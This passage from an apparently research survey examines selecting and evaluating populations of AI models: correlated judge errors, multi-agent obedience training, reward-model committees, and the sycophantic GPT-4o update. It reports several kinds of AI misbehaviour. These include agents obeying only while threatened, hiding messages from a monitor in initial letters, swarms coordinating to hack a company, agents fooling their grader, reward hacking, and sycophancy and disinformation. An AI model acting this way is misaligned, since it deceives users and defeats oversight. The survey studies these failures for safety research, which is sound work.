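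Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs of responses. Each picked the right response 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Wrong reference labels could explain part of this overlap. When a label is wrong, every judge that picks the right response is marked wrong, and such cases make up a larger share of the apparent errors when the judges are very accurate. Randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among weaker judges, but I expect label errors to matter more for these three.

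Nobody has established why the overlap is so large. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It proposes overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and a common architecture as explanations. Reinforcement learning had a small effect in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, which is some evidence that feedback training is not the whole explanation.

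One exception is in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), where Claude's and Gemini's deviations across 62 tasks had a correlation of only 0.12, while the other models averaged 0.90 with one another. How much two models' deviations overlap evidently depends on the task and the pair, so a developer can't infer it from a published average.

### Judges that favour similar models

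Shared errors also distort scores when one model grades another. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of this correlation reflects real ability, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on the multiple-choice version Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

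A judge can favor related models without anything like loyalty to them. If it believes a false answer, it will mark that answer as correct, and related models are more likely to give it. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones, whose correct answers they sometimes marked wrong. If PBT uses such a judge's scores for selection, it copies members that share the judge's errors more often. A committee of reward models (models trained to score answers) has the same problem if its members share a base model.

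### Measuring shared failure before trusting agreement

A developer can measure how much the members' failures overlap by testing them on cases that have known answers and were not used in training or selection. For each case, the developer records which members fail and whether they give the same wrong answer. The developer can then compare the number of cases on which all members fail with the number expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently.

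A common summary is the effective number of independent members:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average error correlation between pairs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine judges from seven model families, which had to decide how one sentence relates logically to another. With ρ = 0.391, nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more could never take the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The reference answers came from a majority of 100 people who often disagreed, so some of these "errors" are defensible readings.

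The formula describes how much independent information the votes contain. It doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be, and because it compares models only in pairs, it can miss cases where they all fail. A developer has to count those joint failures directly. If none appear in N cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N (at 95% confidence). Confirming a rate as low as the 0.001% in the five-model example would therefore take about 300,000 cases with no joint failures.

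Knowing the right answers is the harder part for alignment. A developer can stage situations in which it knows what a model did, but it will still record a lie as a success if the lie fools every member of the population and every investigator.

### What diversity costs

The easiest way to make a population more varied is to add weaker models, but these can outvote the better ones. Chen tested every group of three from 15 models. Majority voting scored below the group's best member by an average of 10 percentage points on a hard set of questions and 2 points on an easier mix. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but reaching that score would require a way to tell which model was right on each question.

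Differences between models are more useful when the models are similar in quality. When Chen matched the members for accuracy, a mixed group of three beat three samples from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, whose errors had little in common with the leaders'. On general preference data, where the leading models were far more accurate, the mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On safety data, where the leaders' advantage was small, the mixed group did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%, though 300 test pairs are too few to draw a firm conclusion from that gap.

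Selection can tolerate a lower average than voting can, because the developer needs only one good member, but the evaluator must be able to recognise it. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) makes a related argument about scientific discovery, that diverse groups search more widely and are slower to settle on a mistaken idea. Suppose one population of ten has an average true value of 75 with a standard deviation of 5, and a more varied one has an average of 72 with a standard deviation of 10. If the values follow a bell curve, the best of ten is typically about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, so a perfect evaluator would typically pick a member with a true value of about 83 from the first population and 87 from the second. An evaluator whose scores were pure noise would pick members with true values of 75 and 72 on average. The varied population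 becomes the better choice once the correlation between score and true value exceeds about 0.39.

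## Shaping motives through selection among interacting agents

In the Capture the Flag and StarCraft experiments, agents learned by playing with and against each other, and the designers cared about how well the agents played. In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, suggested that this kind of training could also shape agents' motives, meaning the goals they pursue across many situations.

Ngo's initial worry was that when agents compete and cooperate in a rich simulated world, they learn much of their behavior in response to each other, without the reward function specifying it. Designers who reward agents for gathering virtual food may end up with agents that communicate, form coalitions and predict what their rivals will do, because all of this helps them get food. Similarly, human evolution selected for reproduction but also produced language, deception and a hunger for power. Ngo's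 later post *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* suggests that the last two may have come from competition with other people.

Correcting a bad motive afterwards could be hard. Ngo imagined an agent that had found hoarding resources useful through most of its training and then got some further training to run a company. It might lose the goal of hoarding, or it might work out that obeying for now is the best way to get more resources later. He thought the second more likely because it takes only one extra inference, while the first requires removing a goal that long training had reinforced.

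### Training agents to obey

Ngo's first proposal was to add instructions from real or simulated people to the environment while the agents' motives are still forming. Agents would get large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. The instructions should often conflict with whatever the agents already pursue, so that only obedience is reliably rewarded. Some instructions might even be for things nobody would want in real life, since the aim is to teach obedience rather than any particular behaviour.

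His second proposal, which he found the most exciting, splits the work between a planner and a worker. The planner gets detailed instructions in ordinary language for a task too complicated for it to do alone. The worker gets the same reward as the planner but sees only the planner's short commands and feedback, never the instructions, so it has to attend to what the planner wants. The designers change the task and the reward partway through, so a worker that stops listening loses reward. They also pair each worker with many planners so that it doesn't just learn one planner's habits.

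Ngo hoped that a worker trained on enough varied tasks would have no goals of its own, because pursuing any other goal would work less well than following the planner in at least one environment. This shifts the burden from the people who judge behaviour to whoever generates the environments, who would need to cover a great many possible goals.

He also suggested some looser changes. If each agent sees only part of the world, it has more reason to follow one that sees the rest. Agents have more reason to listen to each other if they get most of their knowledge that way, perhaps through a permanent record they can all read and write. On tasks that need large-scale coordination, agents achieve little by acting alone, and others may learn to punish them for it.

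### Obedience to what, and to whom?

One reader objected that if a program scores obedience, selection will favour whatever scores well. For example, telling virtual agents to jump and keeping the ones that stay off the ground longest will produce agents that throw themselves off cliffs or climb trees. Ngo said elsewhere in the discussion that he meant obedience to the spirit of an instruction, which is a better target but still requires someone to measure it.

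The same reader pointed out that selection might favour agents that want to live and know that disobedience gets them killed. Those agents would obey only while the threat lasted, and it would be gone outside the simulation. Agents might also become picky about whom they obey. If a population follows a voice from the sky, any agent can profit by climbing a tree and shouting for food, so selection would favour agents that ignore orders unless they exactly match the official format. Ngo similarly worried that agents might learn to obey a broad class of artificial agents but not people. He suggested involving people directly in training, though he expected this to be too expensive for more than a small part of it.

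Another reader argued that the first proposal faces the same problem as Ngo's own story about the company. Agents that already value survival and resources can learn to follow instructions to get both, without ever valuing obedience. Ngo replied that timing should help, because instructions could start perhaps 20% of the way through training, while the company job would come at 99%. Instructions can also directly oppose the motives an agent already has, which is much harder to arrange in a real job. He agreed that the concern remained. His reply seems reasonable, but nobody knows how early such motives would form.

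The planner and worker could also gradually develop a private code. A language model could penalise messages that aren't normal English, but a reader noted that a sensible message can still hide another in the first letters of its words.

To test the results, Ngo proposed putting an agent into unfamiliar simulated worlds with AIs it had never met, ideally ones trained very differently. He would count cooperation as evidence of safety, especially if some agents followed the commands of others. Recent events make that harder to accept. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company, and Anthropic agents that coordinated while pressing a software maintainer to accept malware. A useful test would therefore also have to check what the agents were cooperating on and whether they stopped when a person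 told them to.

In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, Ngo calls the obedience ideas "tentative" and doesn't claim that any of this would work. But he lists new safety techniques as one reason to be interested in multi-agent training.

### Selecting groups instead of individuals

Ngo's proposals borrow from explanations of how altruism evolved. Selection usually works against behaviour that helps others but harms the helper. It can favour such behaviour when the benefit goes mostly to other helpers. In the discussion under *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, one reader quoted an example from the biologist J. B. S. Haldane about a rare gene that makes its carrier jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one-in-ten risk of dying. If the child is the carrier's own, the child has an even chance of carrying the gene, so ten rescues save five copies of the gene and lose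 one, on average. If the child is a first cousin, the chance is one in eight, and slightly more copies are saved than lost. For more distant relatives, more copies are lost than saved.

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) tested what kinds of selection produce altruism in artificial agents. They used two five-player games in which each apple is worth a point. In Cleanup, waste builds up in an aquifer and slows, then stops, the growth of apples in a field some distance away. Each game of Cleanup starts with no apples, so someone has to clean the aquifer, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where other apples remain nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovers. In both games, the selfish choice earns a player more points immediately but hurts the group later.

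Each agent learned from the sum of two rewards:

rᵢ = rᵢᴱ + u(fᵢ)

Here rᵢᴱ is the number of points player i gets from the game, and fᵢ lists how well every player has been doing recently. The function u is a very small neural network, called a reward network, that turns this list into an extra reward or penalty. As in Capture the Flag, learning ran on two timescales. Reinforcement learning quickly adjusted how the agents played, while PBT slowly changed the reward networks across a population of 50 agents. Selection could therefore produce agents whose reward networks rewarded them when other players did well.

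Without any reward networks, PBT produced groups that scored 0 in Cleanup and about 400 in Harvest, which is what players get by grabbing apples as fast as they can. Giving every agent its own reward network and selecting agents on their own points made no difference in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest. This is because an agent whose reward network motivates it to clean helps apples grow for everyone but picks fewer itself. The other four agents outscore it, so PBT eventually replaces it with a copy of a more selfish agent.

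Wang and colleagues found two remedies. The first was to rank agents by how cooperative they had recently been, such as by time spent cleaning, and match each one with others of similar rank. The benefits of cleaning then went mostly to other cleaners. This worked very well, but only when combined with the reward networks, and it relied on a measure of cooperation that agents could not fake.

The second remedy put the reward networks in a separate population from the players' policies. For each game, the program drew one reward network, gave it to all five players, and scored it on the group's total points, while still selecting policies on each player's own points. Because all the players shared the same reward network, it could no longer do well by making one player exploit the others. Even with random matching, this method did as well as grouping cooperators together, and as well as a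 hand-designed aversion to inequality.

The motives that evolved also suited each game. In Cleanup, agents only needed to value other players' rewards, while in Harvest the reward networks became more complex, perhaps because agents also had to stop each other from picking too much. This is decent evidence for Ngo's general claim that designers can influence motives through the environment and the selection rule, though the experiments studied sharing apples rather than obedience. The researchers also let agents see each other's rewards perfectly and left deception to future work.

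A larger problem is that the group of interacting agents did not include people. Readers of Ngo's later post debated whether selection among interacting agents would favour honesty, as it may have in humans, and whether the agents would then be honest only with each other. In the scheme with shared reward networks, selection favours helping anyone whose points count towards the total. If people's interests don't count, there's no reason to expect selection to favour helping them.

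### Why a lineage grows fastest by splitting its copies

Brennan, Lo and Zhao, in *Alignment by Socialization*, study a different kind of group, the lineage made up of all copies of one agent, and ask which lineages grow fastest. In each generation, every copy faces the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, such as sending a document or withholding it. In their example, the environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%. Within a generation, the same choice is rewarded for every copy. Each copy that made the rewarded choice leaves m copies in the next generation, and the rest leave none.

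A copy that always chooses the task succeeds 80% of the time, which is the best any single copy can do. But if every copy does this, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. If 80% of the copies choose the task and 20% choose conduct, each copy succeeds 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, but the lineage survives. The table shows lineages of 1,000 copies over eight generations in which the environment rewards the task and two in which it rewards conduct, with m = 2.

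| Share of copies choosing the task | Average success rate of a copy | Copies after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 74% | 4,408 |
| 80% | 68% | 6,872 |
| 50% | 50% | 1,000 |

To see why 80% is best, let p be how often the environment rewards the task and f the share of copies that choose it. The lineage grows by a factor of mf when the environment rewards the task and m(1 − f) when it rewards conduct. Growth factors multiply over time, so the long-run growth rate is the average of their logarithms:

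I(f) = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

The slope of this curve is p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is zero only when f = p. Since the curve bends downwards everywhere, that is its maximum. A lineage with any other split loses

I(p) − I(f) = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

per generation. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For f = 0.9 it comes to 0.044, so that lineage falls about 4% further behind in each generation. For f = 1 it is infinite. If the environment never rewards the task, p is zero and the fastest-growing lineage never chooses it, so the same formula covers absolute rules.

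Splitting the copies is like spreading money over several investments, and it helps only because copies that make the same choice succeed or fail together. If each copy served a different user who judged it independently, a large lineage would never lose all its copies at once, and always choosing the task would be best. The result also depends on failure being fatal. If a copy that breaks the rule still leaves a fifth as many copies as a successful one, and p is 80%, selection favours choosing the task every time. Many real penalties are milder than extinction, so the 80–20 split is better read as an illustration than as a forecast. The strategy that grows fastest also isn't necessarily the best behaved. A user with a single request may prefer a copy that always chooses the task, because it gets the request right 80% of the time.

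### Three ways to settle the conflict

Nobody knows p in advance for every situation, so Brennan, Lo and Zhao compare three policies a designer could use. They test the policies in 144 equally common situations that differ in how much is at stake for the task and for conduct. In 60 of these, people never reward the task, however valuable it is.

The task-only policy always completes the task. It grows faster than any other policy in a sandbox, a test environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether the task got done, but among people it lasts 1.6 generations on average.

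The fixed linear policy gives each objective a constant weight and chooses the task with probability

f = σ(θ_T u_T − θ_C u_C)

where u_T and u_C are the stakes for task and conduct, θ_T and θ_C are the weights, and σ converts any number into a probability. A lineage with this policy never dies out, but a sufficiently valuable task can always buy it off. Even with the best possible weights, at conduct stakes of 2.5 it breaks an absolute rule more often than not once the task stakes exceed 3.4. It loses 0.074 in growth per generation.

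The learned policy counts. If a situation has come up n times and people rewarded the task in k of them, the policy chooses the task with probability

f = (α + k) / (α + β + n)

where α and β express a starting guess. The task stakes don't appear in the formula, so raising them has no effect. After 20,000 generations this policy loses only 0.005 per generation. It needs about nine encounters with each situation before it overtakes the best fixed weights, though, and in one simulated run it still broke the rule more often than they did in 20 of the 60 forbidden situations. Brennan, Lo and Zhao call this kind of learning socialization when people supply the rewards.

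Selection can produce the same result without any agent learning. Suppose a population starts with many lineages, each with its own fixed f. After n generations, k of which rewarded the task, each lineage's size is proportional to fᵏ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. If the starting values of f follow a suitable distribution, the population's average f follows the counting formula above exactly. But selection can only favour a split that some lineage already has, which is another reason a population's initial variety matters.

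### What later task-only training undoes

Developers may train a well-behaved agent further in a sandbox. Every time the sandbox rewards a forbidden task, the counts shift towards breaking the rule. Suppose the counts start at α = β = 1, and the agent has 100 encounters in which people reward good conduct, followed by n in the sandbox. The chance of a violation is then (1 + n)/(102 + n). It takes 100 sandbox encounters to reach one half, so the earlier experience does protect against a complete reversal.

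Earlier training protects much less against a first violation than against a complete reversal. Suppose an evaluator checks one randomly chosen copy at each encounter. After 100 earlier encounters, a violation becomes more likely than not within 12 sandbox encounters. After 1,000, that number rises to 37, about three times as many, while a complete reversal takes ten times as long. Widely used agents are more exposed because any copy can commit the first violation. An agent that forgets has little protection. If it moves a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome each time, seven sandbox encounters are enough to reverse it, however long people had trained it.

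Brennan, Lo and Zhao also ran these experiments on small neural networks, which took the two stakes as input and output the probability of choosing the task. Some networks learned to predict which action people would reward, while others learned by reinforcement to repeat their own rewarded actions. Some trained on their whole history and others only on the newest observation. All went through 20,000 generations with people, followed by 3,000 in a sandbox, or about 21 encounters per situation.

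| Training target | Memory | Growth lost per generation, after training with people | Violations of absolute rules, after the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the reward | Whole history | 0.0011 | 12% |
| Predict the reward | Newest only | 0.13 | Over 99% |
| Repeat rewarded actions | Whole history | 1.1 | About 0% |
| Repeat rewarded actions | Newest only | 1.3 | 100% |

The predicting network with a full memory behaved much like the counting formula. The reinforcement networks moved towards always choosing whichever action people rewarded more often, which is best for a single copy but ruinous for a lineage. With a full memory, the reinforcement network followed every rule in the sandbox, but this didn't carry over to new situations. When the task stakes were twice as high as any it had encountered, it chose a forbidden task 69% of the time, compared with 9% for the predicting network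 with a full memory. Giving a network an extra input that marked which situations were forbidden didn't help either. One predicting network broke the rule 43% of the time at those stakes with this input and 8% of the time without it.

Memory also preserves bad lessons. When the sandbox came first, with only 14 encounters per situation, the predicting network with a full memory still violated absolute rules about 10% of the time after 20,000 generations with people. These networks are tiny, and Brennan, Lo and Zhao don't claim that language models work the same way, but they propose a similar experiment on one.

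### When the environment rewards the wrong conduct

All of this produces aligned agents only if the environment rewards good conduct, as Brennan, Lo and Zhao stress. Suppose an agent should never share a certain document, but in 30% of generations the evaluator misses the breach and rewards the finished task. Then 30% of the copies in the fastest-growing lineage share the document. More experience only brings the learned policy closer to that rate.

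The model also assumes that agents can't affect p, though in practice they might. According to *Alignment by Socialization*, an independent investigation found that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. An agent that fools its evaluator raises p, and selection then favours it for doing so.

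## Choosing the evaluator and what it scores

The choice of evaluator matters at least as much as the copying rule. An evaluator has to score every candidate with the resources available, and this often rules out the ones that would detect the most.

| Evaluator | Information it has | What it costs | How it tends to err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | The output, and anything they have time to check | Wages for every judgement | They disagree, get tired and miss what they can't check |
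| Learned reward model | The prompt and the response | Human comparisons to train it, then very little per response | Gives high scores to features that merely accompanied good responses in its training data |
| Panel of models | The response, plus any documents or tools the developer supplies | One run per panel member per response | Members share mistakes and favour similar models |
| Users' behaviour | Whether people liked the response and came back | Little money, but users live with the failures | Rewards whatever pleases people at the time |
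| Fixed test suite | The situations its designers thought of | A lot to write, little to rerun | Misses faults nobody anticipated |

Human raters are the usual starting point, but they often disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that two people comparing the same pair of responses typically pick the same one 60–75% of the time. If one response is always better and the raters' mistakes are independent, each rater picks the better one about 72–85% of the time.

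People are also too slow for heavy selection. One of the experiments by Coste and colleagues needed scores for 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, or 12.5 million in all. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human comparisons and train a reward model to score the preferred response higher. The reward model can then score as many responses as needed, but its only input is text, so a response claiming that the model ran some tests and they passed will get the same score whether or not that is true.

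### Committees of reward models

A model that trains against a single reward model may learn to exploit its mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. One defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores. For a prompt q, an answer a and k reward models R₁ to R_k, Coste and colleagues compared three rules:

- **Mean:** μ(q, a) = (1/k) Σᵢ Rᵢ(q, a)
- **Minimum:** minᵢ Rᵢ(q, a)
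- **Mean minus a penalty for disagreement:** μ(q, a) − λ · (1/k) Σᵢ (Rᵢ(q, a) − μ(q, a))²

The penalty is λ, a number the developer chooses, multiplied by the variance of the scores. In this invented example, with λ = 0.5, each rule picks a different answer.

| Answer | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 4 | **6** | 4 | 8 | 2 |
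| B | 6 | 6 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | **5.25** |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | **5** | 0 | 5 |

Answer A has the highest mean score because R₁ greatly overrates it. Using the minimum score removes the effect of R₁'s high score, but it also rules out B because of one slightly low score. The disagreement penalty selects B because its scores vary little, while A's vary widely. But this result depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score doubles the means and quadruples the variances, which leaves B tied with C. If all three reward models had given A a 10, every rule would have selected it.

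Coste and colleagues tested the rules on small language models, using a reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained much smaller reward models on its preferences. In some runs they reversed 25% of these preferences at random to imitate human disagreement. Each committee had five members, trained on the same data with different seeds.

In best-of-n, committees improved the final quality of the chosen answers, as the large model judged it, by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% with reversed preferences. With the minimum or the penalty, quality never began to fall as n grew, even at 12,500. With the mean, it fell only in the runs with reversed preferences.

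Training a model on the committee's score was harder to make safe. The minimum and the penalty only reduced the eventual decline in quality. Adding a small extra penalty for drifting from the original model prevented the decline, with no noticeable downside. With a single reward model, the drift penalty had to be 20 times as large, and quality suffered considerably.

These good results apply to errors that differ between members. The researchers reversed preferences at random, but human mistakes often aren't random. If most raters like flattery, every member of the committee learns to score it highly. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that committees reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all members shared some errors. Committees whose members differed in pretraining seed generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning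 seed, and both did better than a single reward model. But pretraining another model takes far more compute than fine-tuning one.

Later work has tried to reduce the extra memory and computation that committees need. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) seeks to estimate uncertainty from one reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several other approaches. Members can share one network and differ only in a small output layer, or each can have its own small set of added weights. One comparison found the added weights more effective against reward hacking. Developers can also average the weights of several reward models into one. *UMM-RM* itself proposes expanding a reward model into several specialised parts and then merging them. A merged model takes little computation to run, but it produces a single score,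 so there is no disagreement to penalise.

None of these savings removes errors that all the members share, and the 2026 studies of model judges described earlier suggest that such errors are still common.

### User approval and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI combined several candidate improvements to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and released the result. The updated model was sycophantic: it favoured pleasing people over being honest or useful. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

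OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through a release process in which no test measured sycophancy. Fixed test suites covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users, and the people who tried it seemed to like it.

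Some expert testers who talked with the model said it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these vague reservations against good metrics and released the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update partly on a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of rating to help decide whether to release the model. A model trained to please users will probably also please them in a trial, so the trial was weak evidence that the training had gone well. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Thumbs-up ratings show how users felt about a response, but not whether they were better off a month later.

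Ratings were probably only part of the cause. OpenAI suspects that several changes, each of which looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early trial for some launches, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user trials look good.

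### Weighted sums and minimum standards

Before the update, OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress than to stop a release. A test that can stop a release sets a minimum standard, while one that only counts towards an overall judgement is more like one term in a weighted sum. The two approaches can lead to different choices of model.

| Model | Task score | Conduct score | 70% task + 30% conduct | Conduct at least 85? |
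|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 70 | 87.5 | No |
| Q | 80 | 90 | 83 | Yes |

P wins under the weighted sum, and Q wins under the minimum standard. For Q to win under the weighted sum, the developer would have to give conduct a weight of more than 43%. At 45%, Q wins by 84.5 to 83.75.

Now suppose the developer adds a user-approval score with a weight of 20% and shrinks the other two weights in proportion. Users give P 90 and Q 80, so P wins by 85 to 83.6. The weight on conduct has fallen from 45% to 36%, although nobody decided that conduct should matter less. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update describes a similar dilution, though in the reward used for training.

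Minimum standards also have problems. Someone has to choose the threshold, and every model might fall short of it. Above the threshold, better conduct doesn't improve a model's ranking. If the threshold is 85, a model that scores 86 for conduct and 95 for the task beats one that scores 99 and 94. The measured score is also noisy. A model that behaves well in 80% of situations still has about a 13% chance of scoring 85 or more on a test of 100 random situations. A developer can reduce these problems by requiring a minimum first and then ranking the remaining models with a weighted sum. For serious faults, such as deceiving the user, a minimum makes more sense than a weight, because doing the task well doesn't make up for them.

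### Training models to win over an audience

OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much harm user approval does by itself. El and Zou (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Moloch's Bargain*. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles.

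The model wrote two versions of its text for each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people, each with a different life story, who explained what they thought of the two versions and then chose one. The simpler training method then trained the model on the version most of them chose, which amounts to best-of-two selection followed by imitation. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each person had thought.

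The researchers then tested the models on 1,024 new items per task. GPT-4o compared each message with its source material and flagged harmful content. The table gives some results for text feedback. A win rate above 50% means the audience preferred the trained model to the original.

| Task and fault | Model | Win rate | Messages with the fault, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
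| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Across the two models and five faults, nine of the ten combinations got worse, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media.

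Some of the increases are less dramatic than they sound. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% rise is also only from about 23 misleading pitches to about 27, out of 1,024. Qwen's social media posts are stronger evidence, since the number containing disinformation rose from 17 to 49.

The effect also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the life stories with demographic profiles, the models' win rates rose at least as much on average in most comparisons. Misrepresentation and populism still rose by an average of 18% and 19%, but election disinformation didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. Selecting for approval fairly reliably made the models more appealing, but it made them less honest only in some settings.

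The audience could not have penalised most falsehoods, because it saw the messages without the source material. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case with "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description never mentioned silicone. The audience could judge that claim only by how it sounded. Real customers might return a case that turned out to be plastic, and El and Zou suggest that people with outside knowledge might reduce the problem. Their trial with people measured only which pitch made participants more likely to buy. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, so its appeal wasn't limited to simulated audiences.

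GPT-4o's flags are a reasonable but imperfect measure of the faults. They matched human labels on 18 of 20 messages for four of the faults, and on 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement. Such small samples can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%, and at that rate false alarms could make up a large share of the flags for faults that appear in only 1–2% of messages.

### Collab: switching models at every token

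An evaluator can also choose between models while they are writing. *Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) combines existing language models without further training. It chooses which model writes each token (a word or part of a word), using a target reward that represents what the developer wants.

1. Each model proposes ten possible next tokens.
2. For each token z that model j proposes, the system estimates Qⱼ(s, z). This is the target reward that the finished response would earn on average if model j wrote the rest, where s is the prompt and the text so far.
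3. It subtracts a penalty for how far model j's predictions differ from those of a reference model:

   Jⱼ(s, z) = Qⱼ(s, z) − α · KL(πⱼ(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s))

4. It adds the token with the highest J to the text, and every model continues from there.

Here πⱼ is model j's probability distribution over the next token, π_ref is the reference model's, and KL is the divergence from the earlier growth formula for lineages. Suppose α = 1, and model 1's best token has an expected reward of 6.0 and a divergence of 0.5, while model 2's has 6.2 and 1.0. Then J is 5.5 for model 1's token and 5.2 for model 2's, so the system uses model 1's token.

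The estimate assumes that the same model will finish the response, although another may take over at the next token. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that this is a crude approximation, made because planning for every possible sequence of switches would be infeasible.

Their theorem limits how far Collab's expected reward can fall below that of an ideal model trained for the target:

gap ≤ minⱼ [δⱼ + α · KL(πⱼ ‖ π_ref)] + β · KL(ρ* ‖ ρ_ref)

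Each model's developers originally trained it for a hidden reward. The term δⱼ is the largest difference between that reward and the target over all possible ways of finishing the response. The last term measures how much the ideal model's complete responses differ from the reference model's, and β sets its weight. The proof assumes that every model is optimal for its own hidden reward and that the system has the exact value of each Qⱼ. In practice, the system has to estimate each Qⱼ.

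The limit is tight only if one of the models was already trained for something close to the target, and nobody can calculate δⱼ without knowing the hidden reward. The proof also appears to add δⱼ twice, so the formula should probably contain 2δⱼ. An upper limit on the gap doesn't establish Chakraborty and colleagues' conclusion that Collab will improve on the best single model.

The experiments are more encouraging. The researchers tested seven setups, each with two open models, on prompts from a general chat dataset and from one about helpful and harmless behaviour. In all six setups for which they reported average rewards, Collab had a higher average reward than either model alone or best-of-n, by a factor of up to 1.56. In one comparison, switching between similar models did poorly, and adding more varied models raised the reward.

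GPT-4 also compared responses to 300 prompts and judged Collab's at least as good as the alternative's in 50–74% of cases, depending on the setup and the alternative. These figures include ties, so at 50% Collab won no more often than it lost.

An answer can earn a high reward and still be bad. In one example in *Collab*, both models got 10 + 10 + 10 − 30 wrong and Collab correctly answered zero. In another, a user asks what the numeral 2 looks like, and Collab incorrectly describes it as a horizontal line with two vertical strokes. The GPT-4 comparison took harmlessness into account, but the researchers ran no separate test of honesty or safety, so the experiments measured reward and a judge's ratings rather than alignment.

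### ALIGN: competing for a principal's approval

In Collab, the models don't respond to the evaluator's choices. In *ALIGN* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), several agents compete for a high ranking from another language model, the principal, which chooses the final answer.

1. Each agent generates candidate answers to a question. An answer that it reaches in 12 of 16 attempts gets an internal utility of 0.75.
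2. Each agent submits one candidate, picked at random according to its current probabilities.
3. The principal ranks the submissions. The best gets r = +1, the worst gets r = −1 and any others get a value in between.
4. For each of an agent's candidates a, the program adds r times its internal utility to a running total U(a). It then makes the probability of submitting a proportional to exp(ηU(a)).

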